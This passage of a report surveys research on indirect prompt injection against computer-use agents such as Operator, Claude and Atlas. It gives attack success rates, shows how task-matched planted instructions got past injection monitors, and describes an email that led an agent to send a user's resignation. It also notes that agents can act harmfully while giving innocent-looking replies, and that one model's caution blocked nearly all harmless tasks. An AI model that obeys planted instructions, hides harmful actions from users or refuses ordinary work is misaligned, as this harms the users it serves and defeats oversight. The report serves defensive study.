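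Claude 3.5 Sonnet, run with the reference implementation, also did poorly on harmless tasks, completing only 2% of a separate, harder set on the same two sites. Whatever kept it from deleting someone's project also kept it from being very useful, and Anthropic was working to remove that limitation.

In the RedTeamCUA tests, Operator tried to steal data much more often than it succeeded, because stealing a file takes several steps. In the office suite, it tried in 49% of the tests when the user approved everything, but never succeeded. In the chat service, which is designed for sending things to people, it tried in 73% and succeeded in 22%. Simpler sabotage, such as deleting a folder, worked much more often.

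Attackers who guessed the user's task also did better. When Evtimov and colleagues removed any mention of the task from the planted message, the share of attacks that diverted Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 50% to 32%, and none succeeded fully. The RedTeamCUA attacks all matched the user's task, so they represent a dangerous case, such as a false installation guide that the user has asked the agent to follow.

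### What Operator's checks added

Operator's two rows in the table differ only in what the user did. In one, the user approved every request. In the other, the user stopped the task whenever the injection check fired or Operator asked for confirmation while carrying out the attack. Stopping the task in those cases cut completed attacks from 31% to 8%, which is good evidence that the checks appeared at useful moments.

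This result is weaker evidence that the safeguards would protect real people. Liao and colleagues simulated an ideal user who never approved a harmful step, whereas Tang and colleagues found that people overseeing Operator often missed deceptive designs. The rate for real users would probably have been between 8% and 31%, depending on how closely they read the warnings.

The researchers also ran 50 of the most dangerous tests from start to finish, with the agent finding its own way to the page. These are the results for Operator with its checks on:

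| What happened | Tests |
|---|---|
| The injection check stopped the task | 30 |
| A request for confirmation stopped it | 3 |
| Operator never reached the page | 4 |
| Operator ignored the attack | 6 |
| Operator tried but couldn't finish | 2 |
| The attack succeeded | 5 |

Operator reached the page in 46 of the 50 tests. If the attack was visible in all 46, the injection check caught about 65% of them, far below the 99% recall OpenAI had measured. The comparison is rough because the researchers chose these tests for their high success rates. They also ran Operator's model on a Linux desktop, with another model translating its actions, although OpenAI had designed Operator for a browser. But one would expect a monitor to have lower recall on attacks that its developer hadn't collected.

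Confirmations stopped only three attacks, but the injection check usually acted first, so confirmations had few chances to stop more. In a product without that check, they would have had to catch many more.

Developers couldn't easily compensate for gaps in these safeguards by adding their own defences. Liao and colleagues tried two tools for detecting injections, and the better one found only 30% of them. They also added a prompt telling the agent to watch for injections and keep to the user's request, but attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on Operator without its checks still succeeded about half the time. Evtimov and colleagues found that a similar prompt helped GPT-4o considerably but made little difference to Claude.

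### More capable agents

Liao and colleagues later gave the same 50 tests to newer versions of Claude. Each agent again started from the beginning of the task:

| Agent | Attacks completed |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 24 of 50 (48%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38 of 46 (83%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 50 (50%) |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to reach the page 15 times and failed to finish seven of the attacks it attempted. Opus 4.5 had those problems only three times in total. Anthropic had trained Opus 4.5 to resist injections, but it noticed the attack in just three tests, so its greater skill mostly helped the attacker. This result matches an earlier warning from Evtimov and colleagues that more capable agents could be easier to exploit.

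The results for Opus 4.6 are more encouraging because it was the first of these agents to resist mainly by recognising attacks. It reached the page in every test, and in half of them it identified the planted instructions as malicious and carried on with the user's task. It followed the instructions in the other half, even though the attacks all used the same basic formula and nobody had adapted them to the new model.

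A fixed set of attacks becomes less informative as developers train against similar attacks. By December 2025, *ceLLMate* (2025) treated the attacks in the WASP benchmark as too weak to test a defence properly, and replaced them with scripts that behaved like an agent the attacker already fully controlled.

### A competition with 272,000 attempts

Gray Swan, an AI security company, held a public competition in late 2025 because people can adapt when an attack fails. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The competition covered 41 scenarios, and in eight of them the agent used a screen, mouse and keyboard. In nearly all the scenarios, the attack also had to leave no trace in the agent's final reply, since many users read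 nothing else.

Participants successfully attacked every model. In the computer-use scenarios, 3.1% of attempts succeeded, compared with 2.5% for coding agents and 4.8% for agents that used other tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable in computer use, with 16.2% of attempts succeeding. For Claude Opus 4.5 the rate was 1.1%, or about one in 90. An attacker who expects to make money would find 90 attempts manageable, though a casual troublemaker would find it a lot.

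The competition gave attackers some unrealistic advantages. They could see the conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action they needed the agent to take. But their attacks had to work in a single turn, which made the task harder than it would be in real life. The competition tested models rather than whole products, so it doesn't show whether a site block or a person watching would have stopped the attacks.

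OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta helped design the scenarios, and all of them except Amazon have staff among the paper's authors, so this wasn't a fully independent test. Google isn't on that list, and its model came last. Gray Swan hid the models' names from participants, so they are unlikely to have gone easy on any company. CAISI, which also contributed to the analysis, likewise reports in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that every model was vulnerable and that the degree of vulnerability differed sharply between models.

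None of these larger tests included Project Mariner. The closest result is for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the competition didn't measure Mariner's own restrictions and confirmations.

Opus 4.5 scored best in this competition, with 0.5% of all attempts succeeding, and worst in the RedTeamCUA tests, with 83%. Much of the difference comes from what each team counted. Gray Swan's figure includes every failed attempt, while Liao and colleagues used 50 attacks chosen because they had worked well on other agents. Participants in the competition also had to hide what they had done. Opus 4.5 looks less secure when counting scenarios instead of attempts, since people found at least one successful attack on it in 13 of 37 scenarios.

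Attacks that succeeded against strong models were especially likely to work on others. When the team reran the attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% of them worked on each of the other models. One group of almost identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker may therefore not need to know which agent will read a web page.

### Resistance in 2026

Newer models seem to resist known attacks better. Gray Swan's team reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition, and 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but 16% on the later Gemini 3 Pro. Part of that gap exists because participants had developed some of the attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The drop in attack success from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 in the RedTeamCUA tests doesn't have this bias, because the researchers wrote those attacks long before either model existed.

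Anthropic's own results for Claude Opus 5, given earlier, are far lower than the 50% that Liao and colleagues measured for Opus 4.6, but the tests used different attacks, models and safeguards. No outside test described here found a computer-use agent that resisted every hijacking attempt.

Outside testing has at least become more regular. Gray Swan ran its competition again in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection. Reflection is helping to sponsor a three-week contest with large prizes for attacks on finished agents, including the software around the model. This contest would measure users' actual exposure more closely than the earlier rounds did. OpenAI offers rewards for new injection techniques if the researcher shows a realistic way to expose users' data.

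Regular testing matters because results go out of date quickly. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, and OpenAI has introduced GPT-6 Astra since then. A score for last winter's model is a poor guide to this autumn's, which could do better or worse.

### Can anyone solve prompt injection?

In February 2025, Rehberger wrote that people seemed to have accepted that prompt injection was not solvable in itself. Ten months later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) similarly described it as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", much like scams aimed at people.

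The model has to distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest of the text it reads. Training can make it better at this, but an attacker can look for wording that it still gets wrong.

OpenAI responded by training a language model to find such attacks on Atlas first. Before settling on an attack, the model could try it on a simulation of the agent and read the agent's private reasoning to see why an attempt had failed. Outside attackers can't see that reasoning, which gives OpenAI an advantage. The model found strategies that hadn't come up in human red teaming or outside reports, including some that steered the agent through dozens of steps.

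In one attack on OpenAI's Atlas browser agent, a malicious email sat in the user's inbox until the user asked for an out-of-office reply. The agent then followed the email's instructions and sent the user's resignation to the CEO. Atlas was supposed to ask for confirmation before sending an email, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it did in this case. The company trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and released it to all Atlas users, but didn't publish a success rate from before or after.

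The post also advised users to give the agent narrow instructions. This has some support from Liao and colleagues, who found that attacks succeeded less often when the user's request was more specific.

In *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, Nolan (2025) reported that experts called the risks of prompt injection "a feature not a bug" and that OpenAI's view raised doubts about whether agents could ever work safely on the open web.

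The results depend partly on whether the safeguards rely on the model to resist attacks. An agent that is sometimes fooled by a scam is tolerable if other software stops it from doing anything serious. *ceLLMate* tested this idea with browser-enforced rules that limited what an agent could do on GitLab during a given task. The rules blocked all 12 attacks it tried, even though the attacker had complete control of the agent. Twelve attacks on one website is a small test, and a task like commenting on an issue requires very few permissions. An agent that handles someone's email needs permission to send messages, which is the same permission an attacker would need.

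### Harm to real users

The attacks above were all staged. Rehberger leaked his own test data, the universities used copies of websites, and CAISI reported its attack on ChatGPT agent to OpenAI. None of these sources documents a stranger hijacking one of the four launch products and harming a real user.

The best-documented loss is still Fowler's $31.43 grocery order, which involved no attacker. There is also evidence that people have misused the agents against others. For example, Anthropic found advertising spam when it monitored computer use.

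The lack of known victims is weak evidence that the safeguards worked. Attacks may have been rare, since the products had few users at first and criminals had easier ways to steal passwords. Victims also may not know what happened to them. Someone whose phone number leaked from Booking.com would have had little reason to suspect Operator, and Gray Swan's participants showed thousands of times that an agent can do something harmful and then give the user an innocent-looking reply.

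Developers can look for attacks across all their users, so they are in the best position to know how many occur. OpenAI wrote that it could use what it learned from real attackers to improve Atlas, but its post gives no number of attacks or victims.
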